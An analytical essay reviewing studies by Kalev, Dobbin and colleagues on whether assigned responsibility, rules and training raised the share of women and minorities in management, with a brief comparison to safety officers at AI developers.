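# Assigned Responsibility, Rules and Training: What Makes Organizational Programs Work, and What It Implies for Safety Officers at AI Developers

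## How does assigning responsibility differ from writing rules and training people?

Organizations often take on goals outside their main business, such as promoting people fairly, preventing accidents or complying with a new law. They can write rules that limit what managers may decide, train people, or make a specific person or group answerable for progress toward the goal, which is called assigned responsibility. Most large organizations do some of each, and it is hard to tell which one produces results.

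Much of the evidence comes from American companies' attempts to bring more women and minorities into management. Dobbin and Kalev (2017) recount in *Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?* that the civil rights laws and presidential orders of the 1960s required employers to stop discriminating but did not specify how, so personnel departments invented one measure after another. Larger employers had to report the race and sex of their workforce to the federal government every year, so researchers can track how the makeup of a company's management changed after it adopted each measure.

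A company that wants fewer biased promotions could require every candidate for a management job to take the same written test, tie promotions to numerical performance ratings, or open a grievance procedure for people who think a manager passed them over unfairly. These are called discretion controls. The reasoning is that bias enters wherever managers have latitude, so less latitude should mean less bias. The company relies on managers to apply the rule as written, and to everybody.

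The company could instead send its managers on a training course. A typical course covers discrimination law, explains how stereotypes work and suggests changes in behavior. It rests on the premise, from social psychology, that stereotyping is an ordinary habit of mind, that managers favor people like themselves without noticing, and that those who learn this about themselves can correct for it. On this account the fault lies in the individual manager's judgment, so the company need not change who decides promotions or who reviews them afterward.

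A company could instead appoint someone to track its progress. An affirmative action officer compares the share of women among the company's managers with the share in the labor market it hires from, sets a goal for the coming year, and tells each department how it is doing. The officer can also question individual decisions. A diversity manager at a Massachusetts electronics company, quoted by Dobbin and Kalev, described the routine when a manager had an opening to fill: "I would keep asking – why this person, why not that person?"

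This third approach rests on a different idea of why organizations fail. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) starts from the observation that workers tend to ignore newly announced goals and carry on with their old ones, partly because they have too much to attend to and partly because they value the familiar way of doing things. A line manager has production quotas and financial targets to meet. If everyone shares responsibility for fair promotion but no one has primary responsibility for it, the manager will favor the goals that somebody is checking. Even an unprejudiced manager who has just taken an excellent course might still fill the next vacancy by asking around.

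In their 2006 study, Kalev and colleagues group programs a little differently, comparing "responsibility structures" (affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff) with training and feedback for managers, and with mentoring and networking programs for women and minorities. They found the broadest gains after employers set up responsibility structures. Dobbin and Kalev address controls on managers' discretion, such as job tests, mainly in later work.

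### Weber and the specialist with authority

The theory behind assigned responsibility goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1947) gave each office a "sphere of competence" with three components: duties set by a division of labor, the authority needed to carry them out, and defined means of compulsion that the official may use only under set conditions. In his account, officials get their posts on technical qualifications, answer to a superior and put their decisions in writing. The office is their only or main occupation.

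Weber thought this arrangement historically unusual. In a passage reprinted in *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019), he contrasts it with the great empires of the past, whose rulers ran important business through companions and court servants. These companions and servants had no precisely limited powers and received a new commission for each case. Official work was usually a sideline. With a permanent, full-time office, the work gets done even when nobody powerful is thinking about it.

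For the company with the promotion problem, the important part of Weber's model is that duties come with the authority to carry them out. If the company tells an officer to make promotions fairer but gives that officer no right to see promotion files, Weber's account gives no reason to expect much from the appointment. The US government's instructions to its contractors came closer to his model. From 1971, the agency that oversees contractors required them to have a written plan with annual goals and timetables, and a staff member to run it with "authority, resources, support of and access to top management", in the wording Kalev and colleagues cite.

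They call this Weber's advice to bureaucrats, which is a generous reading. Weber was constructing an ideal type, a deliberately pure model that real organizations only approximate, not writing a manual. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, traces the use of "Weberian bureaucracy" as a synonym for traditional bureaucracy to Weber's readers rather than to Weber himself.

A second complication is that Weber's office already contains all three of the company's options: the official follows general rules, needs thorough training to apply them, and holds an assigned set of duties. His account is therefore weak evidence that responsibility can replace rules and training. It supports the narrower claim that rules and training work within an office that someone holds.

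### Offices that exist for show

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gave sociologists a reason to distrust formal structure. Researchers who went into organizations kept finding that people broke the rules, didn't carry out decisions, and ran inspections too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure controls the work so loosely, why do organizations have so much of it?

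Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt such structures to gain legitimacy. Courts, regulators, professions and the public have views about what a proper organization has, and an organization that has those things gets trust, money and protection from blame. They called these views "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking what the structures do, not that the views are false. A No Smoking sign helps protect a building's owner against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. A company's economic forecasts reassure investors even if nobody reads them, and if the plan fails, managers can cite the forecasts to show they were prudent. Equal opportunity programs make applicants and government agencies more likely to trust a company's hiring. Meyer and Rowan also include safety departments among these structures.

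General rules fit particular cases badly, and different outsiders want incompatible things from an organization. Enforcing every rule would disrupt the work and create a record of the inconsistencies. So the organization keeps its formal structure but doesn't make daily work conform to it. This gap between formal policy and daily practice is called decoupling. Kalev and colleagues give an example from universities, where departments now advertise their jobs openly but chairs still ask their friends for leads.

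Meyer and Rowan describe how the gap between formal structure and actual work persists. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look too closely. Goals become vague, and organizations stop paying attention to data on results. A hospital, for example, focuses on treating patients and tries to ignore its cure rates. Inspection becomes a ritual. Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly, and boards and accrediting agencies accept this assumption. Ceremonial compliance means adopting a policy or an office for the legitimacy it brings, with little effect on the work.

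None of this requires bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought the mutual confidence was sincere, and they took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. Their article supports its argument with illustrations, not tests, and closes with hypotheses for others to check. They expected organizations to rely more on efficiency where customers can easily judge the output, and more on ceremony where output is hard to appraise, as in schools, research units and government offices. Fair promotion also seems hard to appraise, because a company can count the people it promoted but cannot observe whom it would have promoted without bias.

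Kalev and colleagues take Meyer and Rowan's argument as a reason to appoint an officer, because policy drifts away from practice when nobody is monitoring it. But Meyer and Rowan cite safety departments, which are also staffed offices, as something organizations acquire for appearances. An appointed officer may therefore prevent this drift, called decoupling, or may be an example of it, and the organization chart would look the same in both cases.

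An office that executives set up for show may still turn out to matter, because in Dobbin and Kalev's view hardly anyone knew which programs worked. Their best evidence comes from discrimination suits, where the plaintiffs' lawyers had every reason to want results. In the count they cite, 87 percent of settlements included equal opportunity training, which they judge to be counterproductive. If those lawyers could not tell a useful program from a useless one, executives who wanted programs only for show could not reliably choose the useless ones either.

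Dobbin and Kalev also borrow a distinction between two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, the company does not carry out its policy. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy faithfully but does not get the intended result. For example, a course that every manager attends but that changes no promotion decisions is means–ends decoupling, and an attendance audit would not detect the failure.

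The same puzzle arises at companies that build advanced AI. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary one called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the first version, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A framework and an officer can earn trust for a developer whether or not they change any decision about a model, which is the situation Meyer and Rowan described.

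### Four arrangements that share the name "accountability"

The confusion about whether accountability works comes partly from people using the word for quite different arrangements. Studies give different results for each, so it helps to distinguish them.

A company can make one person responsible. Weber's solution is to appoint a full-time specialist who follows the numbers and questions other people's decisions. Everyone then knows whose job it is and whom to ask if nothing improves.

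An organization can set up a committee. Diversity task forces typically bring together senior people from several departments, often monthly, to review data on hiring, promotion, retention and pay, look for problems and propose remedies. The members then return to their departments, where they are the first to notice if a remedy has lapsed. Weber observed that committees weigh decisions more thoroughly than one person does, but that they are slower and divide personal responsibility until, in the larger ones, it almost disappears.

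A company can also grade its line managers on results by making progress on diversity part of each manager's performance appraisal, as some companies were doing by 1973. These appraisals hold the person who makes the promotions accountable for the totals, but they don't require any colleague to ask about a particular choice or make the goal anyone's main job. Kalev and colleagues therefore class them with training, as feedback meant to correct a manager's bias, rather than with responsibility structures.

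Finally, someone outside the company can ask the questions. The US Department of Labor's contract compliance office can review the personnel practices and outcomes of federal contractors, and it chooses which ones to visit. Outside oversight often leads a company to appoint someone inside, but a company can have one without the other. In the 2006 sample, 7 percent of federal contractors had never had an affirmative action plan, and 20 percent of firms that had never held a federal contract had written one.

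The specialist, the committee and the regulator are all monitors who review other people's decisions and can ask for reasons. A line manager graded on diversity is the one being reviewed. A company that says it "holds people accountable" could mean that it has monitors or that it grades its managers, and a finding about one does not apply to the other.

### Odds and fixed-effects models

We need data on what happened after an officer's appointment to tell whether the role is effective or ceremonial. The main studies report this data in a form that needs explaining.

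They usually measure a group's presence in management by its odds, meaning the share of managers who belong to the group divided by the share who do not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If 20 of a company's 100 managers are women, the share is 20 percent and the odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. A 10 percent rise in the odds takes them to 0.275, which corresponds to a share of about 21.6 percent. Where women hold only 2 percent of the jobs, the same 10 percent rise moves the share to about 2.2 percent. So a large percentage effect can mean very few people, and the starting share always matters. Researchers use the measure because it lets them compare proportional change in groups of very different sizes. (In the calculations they take the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the small groups from vanishing beside the large ones.)

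The other tool, a fixed-effects model, compares each company with itself before and after it appoints a diversity officer. Companies with diversity officers differ from companies without them. For example, they may be in industries that employ more women, or in cities with a more varied workforce. Comparing the two groups in a single year would attribute the effects of those differences to the officer. Comparing each company with itself removes the influence of whatever stays constant about it, such as its industry or location.

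Factors that change over time do not drop out of the model. Researchers can adjust for the changes they have measured, such as workforce growth or a discrimination lawsuit, but not for the ones they have missed. If a new chief executive who cares about fair promotion appoints an officer and, in the same year, starts privately pressuring department heads, the officer's estimated effect will include the effect of that pressure.

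## What did Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly find in 2006?

Before 2006, researchers had often studied why so few women and minorities reached management, but had rarely studied whether companies' remedies worked. Economists had compared federal contractors with other employers without knowing which programs either group ran. Sociologists knew about the programs but usually had data for only one or two points in time. Kalev and colleagues combined the two kinds of data by taking the federal workforce reports for several hundred workplaces, then phoning the workplaces to ask which programs they had adopted and when.

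### The data and the model

Employers send the reports to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints. Private employers with more than 100 employees must file every year, as must government contractors with more than 50 employees and $50,000 in contracts. Each report counts employees by race and sex in nine broad job categories. The "management" category covers everyone above first-line supervisor, so the study mostly measures entry into the lower levels of management and can't show whether any program helped women become vice presidents.

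The researchers randomly sampled workplaces from nine industries, ranging from food manufacturing to health services, with no more than one workplace per parent company. Half of the workplaces had been filing reports since 1980 and half since 1992. This gave the researchers long histories but tilted the sample toward stable, older firms, whose management changed more slowly than management in the economy as a whole.

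Interviewers reached 833 workplaces, a response rate of 67 percent. The typical respondent was a human resources manager who had been there for 11 years. If respondents couldn't remember when a program began, the interviewers sent them the question in writing and asked them to check the records. The researchers then dropped 125 workplaces, 102 of them because at least one key program could not be dated. That left 708 workplaces and 16,265 workplace-years between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace.

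Over the three decades, white men fell from 81 to 61 percent of managers in the average workplace in the study, while white women rose from 16 to 26 percent. Black women rose from 0.4 to 2 percent and black men from 1 to 3.1 percent. These figures alone don't show how much of the change was due to the programs.

To separate the two, Kalev and colleagues used a fixed-effects model and added year fixed effects, which remove the influence of anything that affected all workplaces in the same year, such as a new law. They measured the makeup of management one year after the programs and adjusted for several dozen other factors that change over time, including workplace size, lawsuits, the makeup of the non-managerial workforce and the local labor market.

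Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly coded each program as present or absent in each year. Each estimate is therefore an average over all the years a workplace had the program, not the change in the first year. The coding also does not measure quality, so a committee that meets twice a year and never looks at a promotion counts the same as one that meets monthly and reads every file.

### Results for the seven programs

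The table gives the change in each group's odds of holding a management job after a workplace adopted a program, with the other programs held constant. "None" means the researchers could not distinguish the change from zero at the usual 5 percent level.

| Program | Workplaces with it by 2002 | White men | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | −8% | +9% | none | +4% |
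| Diversity committee | 19% | −8% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | none | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | 39% | none | none | −7% | none |
| Diversity ratings of managers | 19% | none | +6% | none | −8% |
| Networking programs | 19% | −8% | +8% | none | −9% |
| Mentoring programs | 11% | none | none | +24% | none |

The first three rows are the responsibility structures. Eight of their nine estimates for the three underrepresented groups are positive, and none is negative. The other four programs have twelve such estimates, of which three are positive, three are negative and six could be zero. The claim that responsibility structures produce the broadest gains is based on this difference.

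The responsibility structures produced the broadest gains, but not always the largest. Mentoring helped black women more than full-time staff did, though it had no detectable effect on any other group. Each responsibility structure had a detectable effect on every group, except that affirmative action plans showed no detectable overall effect on black women. That overall result averaged a negative effect in manufacturing and a positive one in services.

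The negative numbers for white men describe changes in their share of management, and most of these firms were growing. In *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces*, Dobbin and Kalev analyze a larger version of the same dataset and note that few firms ended up with fewer white men in management. The number of white men grew a little more slowly.

The table omits one of the most effective measures in the study, special recruitment efforts aimed at women and minorities, because Kalev and colleagues treated it as a control variable. After employers began these efforts, the odds rose 11 percent for white women, 14 percent for black women and 10 percent for black men. Those gains are about as large and as broad as the ones from full-time staff, even though recruitment is a program rather than a responsibility structure.

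The researchers had a good reason to control for recruitment. Lauren Edelman and Stephen Petterson had earlier found that equal opportunity departments did not raise diversity directly, but expanded recruitment programs, which did. Holding recruitment constant isolates the effect of whatever else a diversity officer does. But if officers start recruitment drives, the 11 to 14 percent in the table leaves out part of what they achieve. A company without an officer could also get a comparable gain by recruiting differently, if it kept up the effort.

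### From odds to people

The regressions produce coefficients on the logarithm of the odds, and a reader who wants to know how many managers are involved has to convert them. For committees and white women the coefficient is 0.175:

exp(0.175) − 1 = 0.19, a 19 percent rise in the odds

In the average workplace that set up a committee, white women held 23.0 percent of management jobs beforehand. Then:

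odds before = 0.230 / 0.770 = 0.299

odds after = 0.299 × 1.19 = 0.356

share after = 0.356 / 1.356 = 26.2 percent

A 19 percent rise in the odds comes to 3.2 percentage points. The average workplace in the sample had about 700 employees, about an eighth of them managers, which suggests some 87 managers. A committee would therefore mean nearly three more white women in management, averaged over the committee's life. That is a respectable result for a measure that requires no new hires or consultants.

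The percentage increase was larger for black women, but it amounted to far fewer people. Committees raised their odds of being in management by 27 percent, which increased their share of management jobs from only 1.4 percent to 1.8 percent. With 87 managers per workplace, that is about one additional black woman in management for every three workplaces with a committee. Full-time staff raised black men's share from 2.1 to 2.4 percent. Kalev and colleagues say that even the best programs have modest effects and "will not soon change the look of management".

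Snibbe (2007), in *Diversity Training Doesn't Work*, a news item in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, reported that diversity committees raised the number of black female managers by 30 percent, without giving the baseline. This is the study's most quoted result, and it comes from the study itself, which lists a 29.8 percent increase in black women's share. That figure is slightly too high, because when a group's odds rise by 27 percent, its share must rise by slightly less than 27 percent.

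A more serious difficulty is that many workplaces had no black managers. In *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, a companion study of 814 workplaces from the same survey, Kalev and Dobbin (2006) report no black women in management in 71 percent of workplace-years and no black men in 55 percent. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so in both studies the researchers replaced zero with the equivalent of half a manager. As a result, in a workplace with 87 managers, hiring the first black woman manager roughly doubles the measured odds.

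The researchers tried other substitutes for zero and got similar results, and they added a separate variable to mark workplaces with no managers from the group. But the percentages for black managers are based on a small number of appointments, many of them the first from their group in that workplace. I would put more weight on the direction of these estimates than on their exact size, such as whether one is 12 or 14 percent.

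### Programs in combination

A company with a diversity committee often has several other programs too, and being the kind of company that has many programs may be what matters. Kalev and colleagues tested this by counting programs. White women's odds rose 6 percent with one program, 13 percent with two and 26 percent with three or more. Black women's odds rose only with three or more, and the number of programs made no detectable difference for black men. That makes sense if some programs help black employees and others set them back.

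The researchers then asked whether training, ratings, networking and mentoring worked better alongside a responsibility structure. They used interaction terms, which let each program's effect differ between workplaces with and without a structure. For white women, the coefficient for training without a structure is −0.064, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A structure adds 0.132, so the coefficient for training with a structure is 0.068, or a 7 percent rise in the odds.

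Each of the four programs showed a significant improvement of this kind for one group:

| Program and group | Without a structure | Added by a structure | Sum | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, white women | −0.064 | +0.132 | 0.068 | +7% |
| Ratings, white women | −0.042 | +0.136 | 0.094 | +10% |
| Networking, black men | −0.172 | +0.118 | −0.054 | −5% |
| Mentoring, black women | −0.042 | +0.344 | 0.302 | +35% |

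Almost all of mentoring's benefit to black women came in workplaces that also had a responsibility structure, meaning a plan, a committee or full-time staff. In those workplaces, networking was still bad for black men, but less so. Oddly, white men's odds rose by 34 percent where a company rated its managers on diversity without such a structure, but the increase disappeared when a structure was in place.

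The researchers call the overall pattern striking and conclude that responsibility structures make other programs work better. I think that's plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Of the twelve interactions for the three underrepresented groups, eight are indistinguishable from zero. The other four are more than chance would normally produce, but nobody predicted that mentoring would work better for black women and networking for black men.

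It is also unclear which structure produced the effect. To keep the analysis manageable, Kalev and colleagues merged affirmative action plans, committees and full-time staff into one variable. Plans were in force in 42 percent of workplace-years, against about 5 percent each for committees and staff, so the merged variable mostly measures plans. Its coefficients, 0.081 for white women, 0.007 for black women and 0.042 for black men, are almost identical to those for plans alone. The result therefore shows that mentoring worked better in companies with an affirmative action plan, but it provides little evidence about whether appointing a diversity manager would have the same effect.

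### Regulators and lawsuits

Federal contractors are another test of whether oversight matters, because they answer to an outside monitor. Winning a government contract did not by itself raise diversity in management. Black women's odds of being managers fell by about 4 percent after a contract was won, possibly because employers improved their numbers before bidding and relaxed afterward.

Contractor status changed how some programs performed, training most of all. Roughly the same training seems to have done harm at employers without federal contracts and some good at those with them. Among employers without contracts, it was followed by a 9 percent fall in the odds for white women and an 11 percent fall for black women. Among contractors, it was followed by an 11 percent rise for white women and a 9 percent rise for black men, and the fall for black women disappeared.

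Kalev and colleagues suggest that this happens because the law pushes contractors to make someone responsible for compliance. An equally plausible explanation is that managers take a course more seriously when a federal inspector may turn up. The data can't separate the effect of an internal officer from that of the threat of inspection, because contractors tend to have both.

In the same analysis, full-time diversity staff did less for black managers at contractors than at other employers, which doesn't fit the idea that oversight helps everything. The odds rose 8 percent for black women and 10 percent for black men at contractors, compared with 23 and 27 percent at other employers. Perhaps contractors already had someone doing part of this job under their affirmative action plans, so a full-time appointment added less.

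Actual enforcement had clearer effects than contractor status. After a first discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose 15 percent for white women, 4 percent for black women and 3 percent for black men. After a first compliance review, in which federal officials inspect a contractor's personnel practices, they rose 8 percent for white women and black men. These estimates control for the company's own seven programs, so enforcement seems to have worked partly in other ways.

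In their companion study, Kalev and Dobbin separated reviews by decade and found that nearly all of the effect came from the early ones. After a first review in the 1970s, the odds of holding a management job rose by 34 percent for white women, 18 percent for black women and 28 percent for black men. At a workplace where white women held 15 percent of management jobs, the median, that increase would bring their share to about 19 percent. First reviews in the 1980s raised the odds only for white women, by 8 percent, and first reviews after 1992 had no detectable effect on any group. The workplaces reviewed in the 1970s still had higher odds for all three groups in the 1990s.

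According to *The Architecture of Inclusion* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2007), inspectors in the 1970s went through a company's hiring and promotion practices and asked for specific changes, often ones that had worked at other companies. The Reagan administration changed this approach in 1981. The agency then carried out many more reviews with fewer staff and lighter sanctions, so each visit was quicker and less intrusive.

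I find this the most useful result in the companion study for anyone designing an oversight role, but it has weaknesses. Workplaces first reviewed in the 1970s account for under 5 percent of the workplace-years. Eighteen percent of the respondents who reported a review could not date the first one, so the researchers estimated the year. The early inspectors may also have found the problems that were easiest to fix. Year fixed effects control for improvement common to all employers, but not for a company that had unusually bad practices in 1975 and fixed them by 1985.

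Lawsuits followed a different pattern. Each additional suit raised the odds by 1.5 to 2 percent for all three groups, and companies that had been sued had typically been sued six times. The first suit had mixed effects. Changes of administration made little difference, which fits with a president being able to redirect an agency much faster than the courts. The lawsuit dates are less reliable, because almost a third of the respondents who reported lawsuits didn't know the year of the first, and the researchers spaced the later ones evenly.

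### The authors' checks

The programs were not randomly assigned, so companies may have adopted diversity committees when they were already changing, and a trend that began earlier could look like an effect of the committee. To test for this, Kalev and colleagues added a fake event to the model for each program, dated two or three years before the real adoption. If management had already started to diversify by then, the fake event should have shown an effect and the estimated effect of the real program should have shrunk. In 14 such runs, most of the fake events had no significant effect and the program estimates barely changed.

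Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly also worried that companies with committees might differ in other ways from companies without them. So they reran the analysis seven times, each time including only the workplaces that eventually adopted a given program, to compare earlier adopters with later ones. The results were similar.

Critics had argued that employers in the 1970s relabeled ordinary jobs as management to improve their federal reports, so the researchers also removed the few firms with sudden jumps. They reran the models on data from 1990 onward, where respondents' memories should be better. This meant giving up the fixed effects, because the shorter data had no pre-adoption years for companies that adopted a program before 1990. They also reweighted the sample to match the population it came from, and measured outcomes two, three and four years after adoption instead of one. The main findings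 held in all of these checks. The only one that weakened was the effect of affirmative action plans on white managers, which was significant only at the 10 percent level when the researchers allowed each year's error to carry over into the next.

Sociologists had proposed that the first companies to adopt a practice do so because they want the result, while later ones copy it to look respectable. If that were true of these programs, they should have worked better for early adopters. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly looked at the first 15, 25 and 40 percent of adopters and found no difference. Either the later adopters were more sincere than those sociologists supposed, or a committee set up for appearances can still do some good.

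In *Getting to Diversity*, Dobbin and Kalev (2022) reanalyzed the same survey with 806 workplaces and a stricter test. They gave each workplace its own straight-line trend, so that steady improvement already under way would not be counted as the effect of a program, and the pattern held. Most of the results were also stable when they extended the workforce data to 2015, though they did not record programs adopted after the survey.

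These checks make it unlikely that the findings are an artifact of the statistical model. But they all come from the same research team and the same survey, so they don't show whether other researchers would find the same effects. They also can't separate the effect of the appointment from the effects of other changes a company made in the same year.

### Is this evidence for named accountability?

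People soon drew a simple lesson from the study. Kalev told Snibbe that diversity training was "a sham", sold by well-meaning people who did not know it failed. Snibbe wrote that companies that tackled individual bias had "thinned their pools of women and black managers", and that organizations did best when they held themselves responsible for their goals. That conclusion could easily lead to the advice that a company should name one person and hold that person accountable.

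The negative half of this is overstated. Training and ratings together produced two declines, one rise and three results that could be zero, and neither program was followed by a decline for white women. Shirley Davis of the Society for Human Resource Management objected that good training works and bad training doesn't. The 2006 study can't rule that out, since it averages all courses together. (Davis did not know whether companies that bought her own organization's courses went on to employ more women.)

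The bigger problem with the positive half is that the study's categories don't match the advice. Committees, whose members share the task, had the largest gains for women. A full-time diversity staff, which is closer to a named individual, came second for both white and black women and was about equal to committees for black men. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the gap between committees and staff is small enough to be chance for white women, but probably not for black women.

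The ranking stays roughly the same when the analysis includes more groups. Dobbin and Kalev found that task forces were followed by gains for all seven underrepresented groups they examined, and diversity managers by gains for all but Latino men. But some groups saw larger gains with a manager than with a task force. Black men's odds, for example, rose 18 percent after a company appointed a diversity manager and 8 percent after it set up a task force. So this research doesn't prove that responsibility has to rest with one person, or that a committee is always better than an officer.

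There is a reasonable argument that a committee might work better than a specialist. In the 2007 article, Dobbin and Kalev discuss the law professor Susan Sturm's criticism of Weber's specialist, that a diversity expert with a separate office tends to be left out of the meetings where people make the real decisions. A task force of department heads avoids this problem because its members already make those decisions, and those who are line managers don't have to persuade someone else to cooperate.

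Affirmative action plans are even harder to use as evidence about the effect of making a named person responsible. A plan combines an official, who may have other duties, with goals and a yearly count of the workforce, and the survey asked only whether there was a plan. If white women's odds rose 9 percent afterward, the cause could have been the official, the goals or the count.

Goals do seem to matter somewhat. Kalev and colleagues cite a study of 3,091 contractors by the economist Jonathan Leonard, who found that employers with higher hiring goals made more progress, although almost none reached them. In a later analysis, Dobbin and Kalev measured workforce goals instead of plans and found gains of 3 to 8 percent for five of the seven groups. Those gains are smaller than the ones they found for most groups after employers appointed a task force or a manager, which suggests that goals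 have more effect when someone is working toward them.

The diversity rating is the program that best fits the ordinary meaning of "holding people accountable." It did poorly in 2006, and in the 2022 analysis it was followed by losses for black and Asian American men and no clear change for anyone else. These results seem to be evidence against individual accountability.

In the same analysis, however, bonuses tied to diversity were followed by gains of 10 to 17 percent for five of the seven groups. Dobbin and Kalev left bonuses and several other programs out of the book's discussion, some for lack of space and some because they were too rare to give convincing results. A good result from a rare program is weak evidence, but it's enough to stop me from concluding that personal stakes never work.

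The 2006 study hardly tests rules. It includes a count of formal personnel policies, such as written promotion guidelines, job descriptions and pay grades, only as a control. After each additional policy, the odds fell by about 1.5 percent for black women and black men and did not change for white women. That is a hint that formal rules don't help, but the count combines policies that may have quite different effects, and a proper test came only in 2015.

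The published analysis also doesn't measure how much authority each officer had, although in Weber's account a specialist needs authority as well as duties. The study coded a diversity manager who could question any promotion in the company the same way as one who only organized social events, so the gains of 11 to 14 percent are an average over both kinds of manager.

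## Do rules and mandatory training work without someone to monitor them?

Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev's *Rage against the Iron Cage* (2015) estimated the effect of each formal personnel rule separately, which the 2006 study had not done. It used the same survey and federal workforce reports, this time for 816 workplaces and 18,452 workplace-years between 1971 and 2002. It followed seven underrepresented groups instead of three, adding Hispanic and Asian American men and women.

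Many sociologists expected formal rules to help every underrepresented group. Some feminist scholars thought rules mostly make old habits look fair, as when a job description requires years of uninterrupted service and so excludes parents who took leave. Dobbin and colleagues predicted that some rules would help and others would harm, depending on how the managers who had to apply them reacted.

They sorted the reforms into four types, according to the reaction they expected. Engagement reforms send managers out to find or train women and minority candidates. Transparency reforms tell employees which jobs are open (job postings) and which jobs lead to which others (job ladders). The third type is discretion controls, and the fourth is monitoring by a diversity manager or a federal regulator.

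### Rules on their own

The table lists the groups whose odds of holding a management job changed detectably after each reform, averaged over monitored and unmonitored workplaces.

| Reform | Type | Groups that gained | Groups that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special recruitment of women | Engagement | All but Hispanic men | None |
| Special recruitment of minorities | Engagement | Black men and women | None |
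| General management training | Engagement | White women | None |
| Recruiting women into that training | Engagement | White women, Asian American men | None |
| Recruiting minorities into that training | Engagement | None | None |
| Job tests for managers | Discretion control | None | All but Asian American men |
| Performance ratings | Discretion control | None | White women |
| Grievance procedures | Discretion control | None | All but Hispanic men |
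| Job postings | Transparency | White and Hispanic women | None |
| Job ladders | Transparency | Black men, Asian American men and women | None |

None of the three discretion controls helped any underrepresented group, although judges and plaintiffs' lawyers had favored these controls in discrimination settlements. Recruitment aimed at women produced the broadest gains. In the average workplace, it raised white women's share of management from 22.0 to 24.3 percent.

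Dobbin and colleagues argue that a test can make promotion less fair, even when every candidate has to take it, because managers resent the loss of control and find ways around the rule. At the Swift meatpacking company in the 1950s, for example, white managers told black workers they had failed a test that nobody had scored, and promoted white workers who had never taken it. In a more recent complaint in Ohio, managers testified that they scored multiple-choice tests subjectively and then destroyed them, as company policy required.

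Supervisors can undermine performance ratings by giving higher scores to people like themselves. Grievance procedures depend on employees being willing to complain about someone with power over them, and those who complain often regret it. Almost 40 percent of the 99,412 discrimination charges the EEOC received in 2012 alleged retaliation for a complaint.

A simpler explanation for the effect of tests would be that some groups score lower on them. Dobbin and colleagues reply that average scores vary a lot between the seven groups, while the estimated losses are about the same. That is a fair argument against scores as the main cause, but it doesn't show that managers rebelled. A test that rewards the kind of experience white men more often get would also lower everyone else's chances. The researchers had no data on what managers did with the tests, so they inferred the rebellion from old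 case studies and laboratory work.

They also repeated the earlier check with a fake event. This time the fake event had a significant effect for several combinations of reform and group, although the overall pattern held. The individual estimates are therefore less reliable than the contrast between types of reform.

### What monitoring changed

Dobbin and colleagues then estimated the effect of each discretion control and transparency reform separately for workplaces with and without a monitor. The rules looked worse in workplaces without a monitor than they had on average across all workplaces. After a company without a monitor adopted job tests, the share of management jobs held by each of the seven groups fell by 10 to 17 percent.

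A 10 percent loss would reduce white women's share of management jobs in the average workplace from 22.0 to about 19.8 percent, or two fewer white women among some 87 managers. Black women held 1.3 percent of management jobs, so a 14 percent loss would mean about one fewer black woman in management for every six workplaces.

The next table shows the change in each group's odds after a workplace adopted job tests, depending on which monitor it had. (The figures in the first column differ a little from the losses in share because they are changes in odds.)

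| Group | No monitor | Federal contract | Diversity manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | −13% | +8% | 0% |
| Black men | −13% | −3% | −24% |
| Black women | −14% | 0% | −20% |
| Hispanic men | −15% | +7% | +4% |
| Hispanic women | −17% | +5% | −5% |
| Asian American men | −12% | +8% | +4% |
| Asian American women | −13% | −4% | −6% |

The harm from job tests more or less disappeared at federal contractors, and the improvement was statistically significant for every group except Asian American women. The evidence that diversity managers reduced this harm is much weaker. At companies with a diversity manager, most of the estimated harms were smaller, but none of those improvements was statistically significant, and the tests did significantly more harm to black men.

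Diversity managers had better results with other rules. Unmonitored performance ratings favored white men and hurt white women. After companies with a diversity manager introduced ratings, the odds rose by 21 percent for black men, 29 percent for black women and 23 percent for Hispanic women. The difference was even larger for Hispanic women when companies introduced job ladders, as their odds fell by 10 percent without a monitor but rose by 26 percent with a diversity manager.

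One possible reason is that job postings, job ladders and performance ratings show an officer which job is open, who is eligible for it and how supervisors rated them. The officer can then ask why a particular person shouldn't get the job, which is hard for a manager to dismiss. If the manager can answer with a test score, the discussion may go no further.

Grievance procedures remained a problem even with monitoring. When a company without a monitor set up a grievance procedure, six of the seven groups lost between 3 and 12 percent of their share of management. Having a federal contract made no detectable difference to the procedure's effect on any group. Having a diversity manager turned the loss for black men into a gain, but white women, Hispanic women and Asian American men still lost ground.

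Dobbin and colleagues estimated 80 interaction terms, one for each combination of five rules, two monitors and eight groups, including white men. Monitoring significantly favored diversity in 27 of them and worked against it in three. Three of the 27 are declines for white men, which leaves 24 improvements among the 70 estimates for underrepresented groups. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results among 70, so monitored workplaces do seem to differ from unmonitored ones. But the researchers acknowledge that in many cases monitoring "merely eliminates negative effects". A company that adopts a test and then adds a monitor may therefore end up no more diverse than if it had never adopted the test.

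Recruitment and management training programs are an important exception to the idea that programs fail without a monitor. Their interactions with both kinds of monitoring were weak and had no clear pattern, so the researchers left those interactions out of the final model. Managers who visit a women's college to find candidates are already doing the work, so a monitor may have little to correct.

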